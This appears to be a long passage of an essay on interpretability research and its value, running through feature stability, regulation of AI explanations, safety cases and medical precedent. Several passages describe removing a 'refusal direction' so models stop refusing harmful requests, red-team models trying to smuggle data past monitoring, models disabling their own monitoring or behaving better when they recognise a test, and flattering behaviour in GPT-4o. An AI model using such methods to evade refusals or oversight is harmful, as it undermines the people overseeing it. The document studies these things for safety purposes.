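Defenders of interpretability had used induction heads to show that models can gain abilities suddenly, and hence that studying mechanisms helps people foresee what future systems will do. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, replies that behavioural measurements revealed the sudden gain first. Researchers tracked the loss during training and tested whether the model could copy a random series of tokens. Looking inside the model added only that the induction heads appeared at the same time.

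Segerie thinks researchers usually observe what a network does before they understand the mechanism, and he asks whether there are any counterexamples. In grokking, a network starts to generalize long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers noticed this in the network's behaviour and only then looked for the mechanism. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell. Two months later Imagen could, although nobody had explained the problem mechanistically. Segerie suggests that people who want to know what future systems will be like read the latest machine learning papers rather than study mechanisms.

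H3 is a partial counterexample to Segerie's view. Its designers identified an ability that existing state-space layers lacked, inferred that this was holding them back, and built a layer that did better. They used what people knew about one architecture to judge another. But H3 also partly supports Segerie, because its designers relied most on a behavioural test that someone who had never looked inside a transformer could have invented. A more recent counterexample is the early warning from the "toxic persona" feature, though it concerned the model in training and not a future kind of system.

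The claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning has also not held up well in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a set of examples illustrates. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model saw ten worked examples of a task, such as pairs of words related in the same way, and had to answer an eleventh. To see which heads mattered, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages, which removes the information specific to that prompt.

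Some attention heads act partly as induction heads and partly as function vector heads, which had confused earlier experiments. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads did about as little damage as disabling heads chosen at random. Disabling the function vector heads did a lot of damage, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

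Much of the disagreement comes from which measure is used. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, based on the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The task matters too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, disabling the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

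A developer who relied on the 2022 hypothesis to control how large models learn from examples would therefore have concentrated on the wrong heads. Understanding the mechanism in small models would not have prevented this mistake, but it did produce a claim specific enough for others to test and correct. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, which may explain why the two are easy to confuse.

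### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

Another finding carried over because people knew which part of the design caused it. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see. If none of them is relevant, the head must still put its attention somewhere, often on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues, who named these tokens attention sinks in 2023, used them to explain why models broke down when engineers saved memory by discarding the oldest tokens. Keeping the first few tokens solved the problem in the Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families, which could then handle texts of four million tokens.

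In gpt-oss, the open models OpenAI released in 2025, each attention head has an extra learned term that lets it attend to nothing. Anyone who knows why attention sinks form can understand the reason for this change and predict that an architecture without a fixed total of attention shouldn't need sinks. An explanation of Llama 2 that nobody had read might account for every effect of its sinks, but a designer would not know from that alone which part of the architecture to change. Potts counts the study of attention sinks as interpretability, although he says such work often relies on intuition and unstructured experiments.

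In an example closer to safety, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether a chat model refused a request. They tested 13 open models from several families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction separately for each model, by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the direction made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

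Every model has its own refusal direction, but a program can use the same recipe to find it in a new model without anyone studying that model. This looks very much like ARC's reply, because the method transferred and the results had to be computed again. A person still had to suspect that refusal might have such a simple form and choose which two sets of requests to compare. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that can each control refusal, so the original account was too simple. The recipe was still useful enough in 2026 for the automated researchers to build on it when they reduced jailbreaks.

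Studying a model's mechanism has produced fewer known successes in safety than in engineering. Potts, who is optimistic about the field, wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story in safety. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing the training and the standing instructions, as far as the public knows without any analysis of the mechanism. Potts wrote this shortly before Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

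### Two autoencoders, one model

Before people can carry a finding about features from one model to another, they need to agree on the features of a single model. Sparse autoencoders don't reliably provide that agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random numbers each autoencoder started from.

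Each feature has two directions, one that detects it in the activations and one that writes it back when the autoencoder reconstructs them. An algorithm paired the features of the two autoencoders so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if both of its directions matched it to the same partner and each lay within about 45 degrees of the partner's. This standard is fairly generous, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The proportion of shared features was 42% on Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder.

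Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a researcher with a single autoencoder would have missed some interpretable features without knowing it. Longer training increased the overlap and larger autoencoders reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, and earlier studies that used it on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

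Later studies make the result less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and on average a feature had about a 75% chance of recurring. The features that rarely recurred mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments. Deleting these unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones are active less often.

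As a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work that fits this result, having found that the spaces covered by features are similar even in different language models.

Ghosh and colleagues show why differences between autoencoders' features are easy to overlook. They trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and compared the smaller runs with the largest. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve most of the model's predictions, but only 2% of its features closely matched those in the largest run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the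 same features would appear in another run.

All these comparisons are within one model, so they don't directly measure transfer between models. They do suggest that a single feature is a poor basis for a lesson, and that a group of features, or a finding confirmed in several runs, is a safer one. The features that matter for safety may still vary more than most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that rare or context-specific features vary most, and a feature for deceiving an overseer would probably be rare. The small average effect that Gerasimov and colleagues measured doesn't settle the matter, because a feature that matters once in a million conversations would hardly change an average.

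### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a model even if they can't put what they learn into words. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by training only on games against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for concepts that chess players didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

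They represented a concept as a direction **v** in the network's activations. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, and the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. At step t, call the activations **z**⁺ₜ in the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ in a rejected one. An algorithm looked for the **v** with the smallest total of absolute values such that

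**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step t

The concept is then at least as strongly present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total small favours directions that involve few neurons.

The researchers next trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, and tested whether it improved on new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They removed 27.1% of the remainder because those could be built about as well from patterns in human games as from patterns in AlphaZero's own. When the training worked, a short course on selected positions brought the weaker network to a level that would otherwise have required 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This supports ARC's reply to some extent, since knowledge passed from one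 network to another with no human in between, although both were versions of the same program.

Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

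| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three, and got worse on two. In one puzzle AlphaZero provokes a small weakness in front of the enemy king so that it can later sacrifice its queen for long-term advantage, which goes against what players learn about the value of the pieces. One player called an idea in another puzzle useful but "not natural".

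The study is small, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from players learning to expect strange moves, or from the later puzzles being easier. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The counts in the study imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

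The experiment falls between having an explanation that people understand and having one that nobody has read. Nobody interpreted the directions in AlphaZero's activations, and the researchers admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. But an algorithm could still use the directions to choose examples that experts could learn from. Something similar might help safety researchers recognize a kind of deception that they can't define. It would be harder to check what they had learned, because the grandmasters had a far stronger player to check their answers, and no one has an equally trustworthy way to judge whether a model is deceptive.

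### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians have the longest experience with results that people trust but can't take in. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They argued that if some map needed five colours, a smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest such map, because a four-colouring of a simpler map could always be extended to cover the arrangement. The computer needed over a thousand hours, and no one could repeat its work by hand.

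Many mathematicians were unhappy with this. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston wrote that he thought their reaction had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. They also wanted to understand why it was true. For Thurston, the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and proofs were one way to do that.

He had seen results spread faster than understanding. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a form few people could absorb, and within a few years others were leaving the subject, partly because they expected him to finish it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into spreading the ways of thinking behind his theorems, and a large community went on to develop them.

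The four-colour theorem fits this view fairly well. Other mathematicians can use the result in their own proofs without having followed the computer's checks, so the fact carries over fully. Doubts about errors have also faded. In the 1990s another team found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer verified every logical step. But discharging, the technique for showing that a list of arrangements is complete, has led to more new mathematics than the thousands of individual checks, because people understood it and could adapt it to other colouring problems.

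Checking by machine can also lead to understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help in verifying a theorem of his own, because he wasn't completely sure of the proof. A group led by Johan Commelin rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Because people had to break the argument into pieces small enough for the computer, Scholze learned what made it work, which he had not known when he wrote it. If a program had written and checked the whole proof, he would have been just as certain of the theorem but might not have learned why it was true.

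The precedent is probably too favourable for safety work. A theorem stays true, so mathematicians can use it for centuries even if they never understand its proof. An explanation of a neural network applies only to that network's weights. When the developer trains a new model, the old estimates don't apply to it, and unless people have learned something more general from them, they can reuse only the search.

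## Do regulators and the public require that somebody understands the mechanism?

Few rules require that somebody understand how an AI system works, even though the officials who decide whether a company may use one have to answer to people who will never examine it. Mathematicians, by contrast, could accept the four-colour theorem without following every check because anyone who doubted the result could run the program again.

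The word "explanation" covers several different demands, which causes part of the confusion. When a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan, its supervisor may want evidence that the network performs well, such as the share of approved borrowers who later default. A rejected applicant may want the reasons for the rejection. Either might also want an account of the mechanism, meaning how the network turns an application into a score. The bank could show that few approved borrowers default and still be unable to give a reason for any refusal. It could also give a true reason, such as low income, without knowing how the network weighs income against other factors.

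An explanation that no human reads would mainly help the supervisor estimate how often the network goes wrong. It might also help an algorithm identify the reasons for a decision, but nobody would understand the mechanism any better.

### Rules about performance and use

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as the employer. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate, but they must describe its ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable".

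The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. This is roughly what a driver needs to know about a car. Mechanistic anomaly detection could help overseers watch for anomalies without anyone having to read the explanation behind it. But Article 14 also requires them to stay aware of the temptation to rely on a machine automatically, and it is hard to question an alarm that comes with no explanation of its cause.

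Neither article applies yet. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the EU postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles, which may settle how much understanding is enough.

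Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate code of practice, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Those who sign have to give the EU's AI Office "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and describe the conditions under which it would no longer hold. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and add a safety margin for the limits of their tests, but none of these steps requires them to explain the model's mechanism.

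The code even lists techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety measures. ARC's estimates are only best guesses, so they don't give such guarantees. Under the code, people do still examine the model's behaviour. Developers have to test in an open-ended way for unexpected behaviour, and submit at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that others can interpret the results for themselves.

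Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or no evaluator can be found. Their access may include the model's activations and gradients. An evaluator could then run an algorithm that searches for an explanation, or personally study the model's features.

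American bank supervisors now put less weight on theory than they once did. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks still have to consider whether a model is conceptually sound. But the agencies write that while examining a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, other checks, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", may be more practical in others. A bank could therefore compare its model with another model instead of using interpretability measures. The agencies also expect banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes and to have independent experts challenge the model.

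The guidance is not binding, and a bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask the industry for information about such models. For now, the guidance doesn't settle what a supervisor should accept from a bank that uses a frontier language model.

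Laws on outside audits also focus on performance and procedure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them to hire an auditor, but the Act doesn't. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In these audits, the auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which doesn't require examining the model's internals.

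### Rules about reasons

The clearest European right to an explanation is in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's part in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation has to be good enough for a consumer to challenge the decision effectively. A list of weights would be useless for this, and so would an explanation of the network that is too long to read.

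It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the European Union did not postpone that date when it amended the Act. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity keeps AI out of some markets. He gave the example of mortgages, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so being unable to see inside a model is a legal obstacle to using it.

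The American rule on credit decisions is narrower than this suggests. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant has to give a statement of reasons, which must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It also says the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

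An explanation that no human has read might therefore remove the obstacle Amodei describes. An algorithm could use it to find which facts in the application made the most difference to the network's answer, and print the top few. That list might be more faithful to the network than the approximations lenders use now. This method would fail if the answer depended on a pattern that no ordinary word describes, because the lender would then have no principal reason to state.

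Amodei also mentions high-stakes settings in finance and safety where companies can't use AI because they can't put limits on its errors. The obstacle there is a lack of the sort of evidence about performance that ARC wants to supply. Amodei doesn't think governments should yet make companies study how their models work inside, since it isn't clear what a law should tell them to do.

### Rules that come closest to the mechanism

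The AI Act comes closest to requiring an account of the mechanism in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties. Under *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works". Article 13, which does create a duty, refers only to interpreting the output. A court could read the recital as calling for more than that, but "how the AI system works" may mean only what a good manual would contain.

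The amendments of July 2026 gave the AI Office a more direct power. It can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" when the systems are built on the company's own general-purpose model or are part of the largest online platforms. During an inspection, its officials can question staff, and it can impose a daily penalty on a company that refuses to give correct or complete answers. A company that relied on an unread explanation could hand over the file and the program that uses it, but its staff might not be able to tell an official why the model had done something. The amended text doesn't define "explanations", so it is unclear whether "we don't know, but here is our estimate of how often it happens" would be an acceptable answer.

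| Rule | What it mainly demands | Could an unread explanation help to meet it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Evidence of performance, guidance on using outputs | Yes, with accuracy figures | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People able to oversee the system | Partly, by raising alarms | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for a decision | Only if the reasons can be put in words | August 2026, though perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
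| EU code of practice, safety chapter | A justification that risks are acceptable | Yes, as evidence for a risk estimate | Voluntary |
| US bank guidance | Validation suited to the model | Yes, as one kind of check | Not binding, excludes generative AI |
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons for refusing credit | Only if the reasons can be put in words | In force |

### A safety case with a step nobody can read

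The kind of justification the code of practice requires is close to a safety case. Developers have begun to write such arguments, and researchers have sketched more ambitious ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for safety case reviews before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. In its 2025 *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of one of its models acting on its own to help cause a catastrophe is very low but not completely negligible. It asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review the argument.

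These arguments don't depend on a full account of the mechanism, which nobody has. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume that the model is well-intentioned. A red team builds models that try to smuggle out secret data, and the developer shows that its monitoring catches them. The argument depends on whether the red team tried hard enough and whether real use will resemble the test. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, relies on a training method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. An assessor has to believe that a model which does well in such debates is mostly honest to accept this argument.

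An unread explanation could enter a safety case as evidence for a probability. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model is very unlikely to disable its own monitoring at any time in the coming year, and that the model performs a million tasks a day. An algorithm estimates from the explanation that the model does this once in a billion tasks. Over the year, the expected number of failures is

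365,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.365

which means about a 31% chance of at least one failure. So the developer would need an estimate nearer one in a hundred billion, which brings the chance down to about 0.4%.

An assessor can examine several parts of this argument in the ordinary way. They can read the program that decides what counts as disabling the monitoring, because it is short. They can question the assumptions about which tasks the model will receive, and the general method for turning explanations into estimates, a method ARC wants people to understand. But they can't examine the explanation itself in this way, because it may consist of hundreds of billions of numbers.

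A computer can't check a heuristic explanation as completely as it can check the proof of the four-colour theorem. If a computer confirms every step of a formal proof, the theorem is true. A computer can also confirm that an estimate follows from a heuristic explanation, but an assessor would have to trust that the explanation has left no structure out, because repeating the calculation doesn't test that assumption. If the explanation has missed a connection between rare conditions, the estimate may be far too low even though the calculation is correct.

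An assessor could still test it from outside. The assessor could compare the algorithm's estimates with observed frequencies for events common enough to count, though success there may not extend to rare ones. A second team could search for structure the first team missed. The assessor could also plant failures, a method borrowed from auditing games, by training copies of the model to misbehave when, for example, a particular nine-digit number appears in the input. The assessor would then know the true failure rate and could ask the developer, who isn't told the trigger, to estimate it.

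If the algorithm finds all of 30 planted failures, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten failures of that kind. Suppose the assessor had previously thought there was a 5% chance that the real model contained such a failure. If the algorithm misses one in ten, a clean result lowers this to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

This reduction is useful but falls far short of one in a hundred billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes the general point that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger. Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues warned about their benchmark of hidden behaviours.

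A safety case that people can read may still miss a danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, written in plain English, should have identified the danger that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A readable argument lets an assessor find errors, but the assessor still has to look for them.

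### Medicine approves drugs it does not understand

Drug regulators have long accepted treatments whose mechanism nobody knows. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for over half a century without agreeing on why it helps. American law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but it doesn't require that anyone know the mechanism. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer has to say so on the label.

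The philosopher Alex John London used this precedent in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to answer people who thought doctors should not rely on even accurate systems if their results can't be explained. Medicine's knowledge of causes, he wrote, is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. When it is, explaining a result matters less than being able to produce it and verify that it is accurate. He argued that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it meant using less accurate systems. He wanted regulators to make sure instead that somebody has validated each system for its particular task.

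The history of heart drugs supports him. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart produces many extra beats, so doctors reasonably gave them drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats they suppressed. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The mechanism that doctors relied on was real, but it was only part of what the drugs did, and this partial understanding had made them confident in a treatment that killed people.

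Critics of London's position can point to a case in which accuracy was misleading. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers decided against using the neural networks. They could read and remove the asthma rule in the simple model, but they didn't know what similar rules the networks had learned.

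London could fairly reply that the researchers had only tested accuracy on old records. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the network's advice or to ordinary care would have exposed the fault, but only through the deaths of people with asthma. A reader with some medical knowledge found it without harming anyone.

Cynthia Rudin rejects the choice between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that with well-structured data, such as a table of defendants' ages and past offences, models that people can understand are often as accurate as black boxes. This is a strong objection to many opaque models in courts and hospitals, but it doesn't help with frontier language models, because nobody has built an understandable model that can do the same work.

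The precedent from medicine is weaker for frontier models, because their tests may lack several strengths of a clinical trial. A trial tests the same drug that patients will later take, whereas developers often replace or retrain a model within months. A trial also measures the outcome that matters, such as death, in people like those who will use the drug. Tests of a model's willingness to undermine its developers have to use invented scenarios, because real attempts could do harm. Finally, a drug's effect on a patient's liver doesn't depend on the liver recognising a trial, but a model might behave better if it recognises a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested.

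Rare harms are a problem with both drugs and AI models. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that only one patient in 10,000 suffers. Regulators tolerate this partly because doctors report side effects after approval, and the drug can be withdrawn after harming a limited number of people. The same approach may work for a misuse of a model that affects one user at a time. It is poorly suited to a failure that could be catastrophic the first time it happens, or that might occur in every copy of a model at once when conditions change.

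Medicine still relies on some knowledge of mechanisms. Before a company may give a new drug to people, it normally has to test it on animals or cells and study how the body absorbs and eliminates it. Regulators want this partial account because it helps predict which doses and drug combinations could be dangerous. An unread explanation of a model could serve a similar purpose if people used it to estimate what the model would do in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage, but only if somebody thought to ask about those situations.

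### What the public says it wants

Most people say they want AI systems to be interpretable, but many will give this up for accuracy when the stakes are high. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in total (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Participants valued interpretability whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person, and whether its accuracy was higher or lower. They considered it most important when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in these same situations.

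This seemingly odd result is understandable. When lives are at stake, people want everything that might improve a decision, but if they can have only one thing, they want the decision to be right. Nussberger and colleagues still worried that public opinion could encourage the spread of opaque systems in the most serious decisions.

Citizens' juries give people more time to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors heard from experts and then chose between three AI systems in each of four situations. The most accurate system gave no explanation, and the one that gave a full explanation was the least accurate.

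The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more for shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. Jurors who wanted explanations said that people could learn from them and do better next time, and that explanations would help humans find and correct bias. A rejected applicant can learn from "you have no experience of managing people" but not from a description of attention heads, so the jurors mostly wanted reasons for decisions about job applicants.

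People answer differently when surveys offer them other choices. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023) surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain. Only about one in ten agreed that making the most accurate decision was more important than explaining it. About three in ten wanted humans always to make the decision and be able to explain it, an option that van der Veer's jurors didn't have. In a repeat of the survey, published in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70% wanted AI to be regulated and fewer than half were willing to trust it. People who want regulation may be content for somebody else to understand how AI works, as they are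 with bridges and medicines.

All of these studies assume that somebody knows how accurate the system is. The jurors could choose accuracy because the organisers told them the figures. Nobody can tell the public how often a frontier model would act against its users if its inputs suggested that nobody was monitoring it. The studies therefore don't show whether the public would accept such a figure if it came from an explanation that no human had read.

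People also apply a double standard to machines. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people were reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they thought they understood human doctors better. Their sense of understanding doctors was largely an illusion, and it weakened when the researchers asked them to explain how a doctor reaches a diagnosis. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. A Google advertisement for a skin cancer app also attracted more clicks when it included such an explanation, but this doesn't show that the people who clicked were any better at telling a good app from a bad one.

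### Trust that is greater and trust that is better founded

An explanation makes people's trust in a system more justified if it leads them to rely on the system more when the system is right and less when it is wrong. Experiments suggest that many explanations fail to do this.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its answer, and others saw only the answer. Across a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its answers. But they didn't follow the model more closely when its answers were good, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three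 bathrooms. The researchers think the extra detail distracted them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI assistant to help them judge reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. The assistant was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. With explanations, people working with the assistant did no better than when they saw only how confident it was.

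Medical training doesn't seem to ensure that doctors act on evidence that a model is faulty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing trouble from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. Other clinicians saw a model with a deliberate bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. This model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 when it came with heat maps that pointed to irrelevant parts of the image. The difference between these two drops was too small to rule out chance. These clinicians had evidence of the fault in front of them, as did the users whom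 Adebayo and colleagues tested, and most of them didn't act on it.

Explanations do help in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. People relied less on wrong answers when a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation made little difference. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

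These experiments used small models and simple explanations for people making individual decisions, so they provide little direct evidence about a specialist with months to study a frontier model. They do suggest that an assessor should look for evidence about the mechanism that is easy to check. A fluent account that takes a year to verify may persuade people without protecting them. A planted failure is easier to check because the assessor already knows the answer and only has to see whether the algorithm finds it.

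## Can summaries written by AI systems make up the loss?

An assessor who can't read an explanation could have an AI system read it, and then question that system in plain language. If this worked well, it would reduce all four losses. A developer could ask why a model flatters its users and get an answer to act on. The system could also search the explanation unprompted and report anything a sensible person would find alarming, so nobody would have to name the failure first. People could test a finding on the next model if it were written as a sentence, which they can't do with a few hundred billion numbers. A lender or a regulator could have its reasons in words. People still wouldn't have read the explanation, but they would partly understand whatever they had asked about.

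Nobody can try AI-written summaries yet on the kind of explanation ARC wants. But several tools already turn a model's activations into ordinary language, and researchers have measured how much those tools help.

### Turning activations into words

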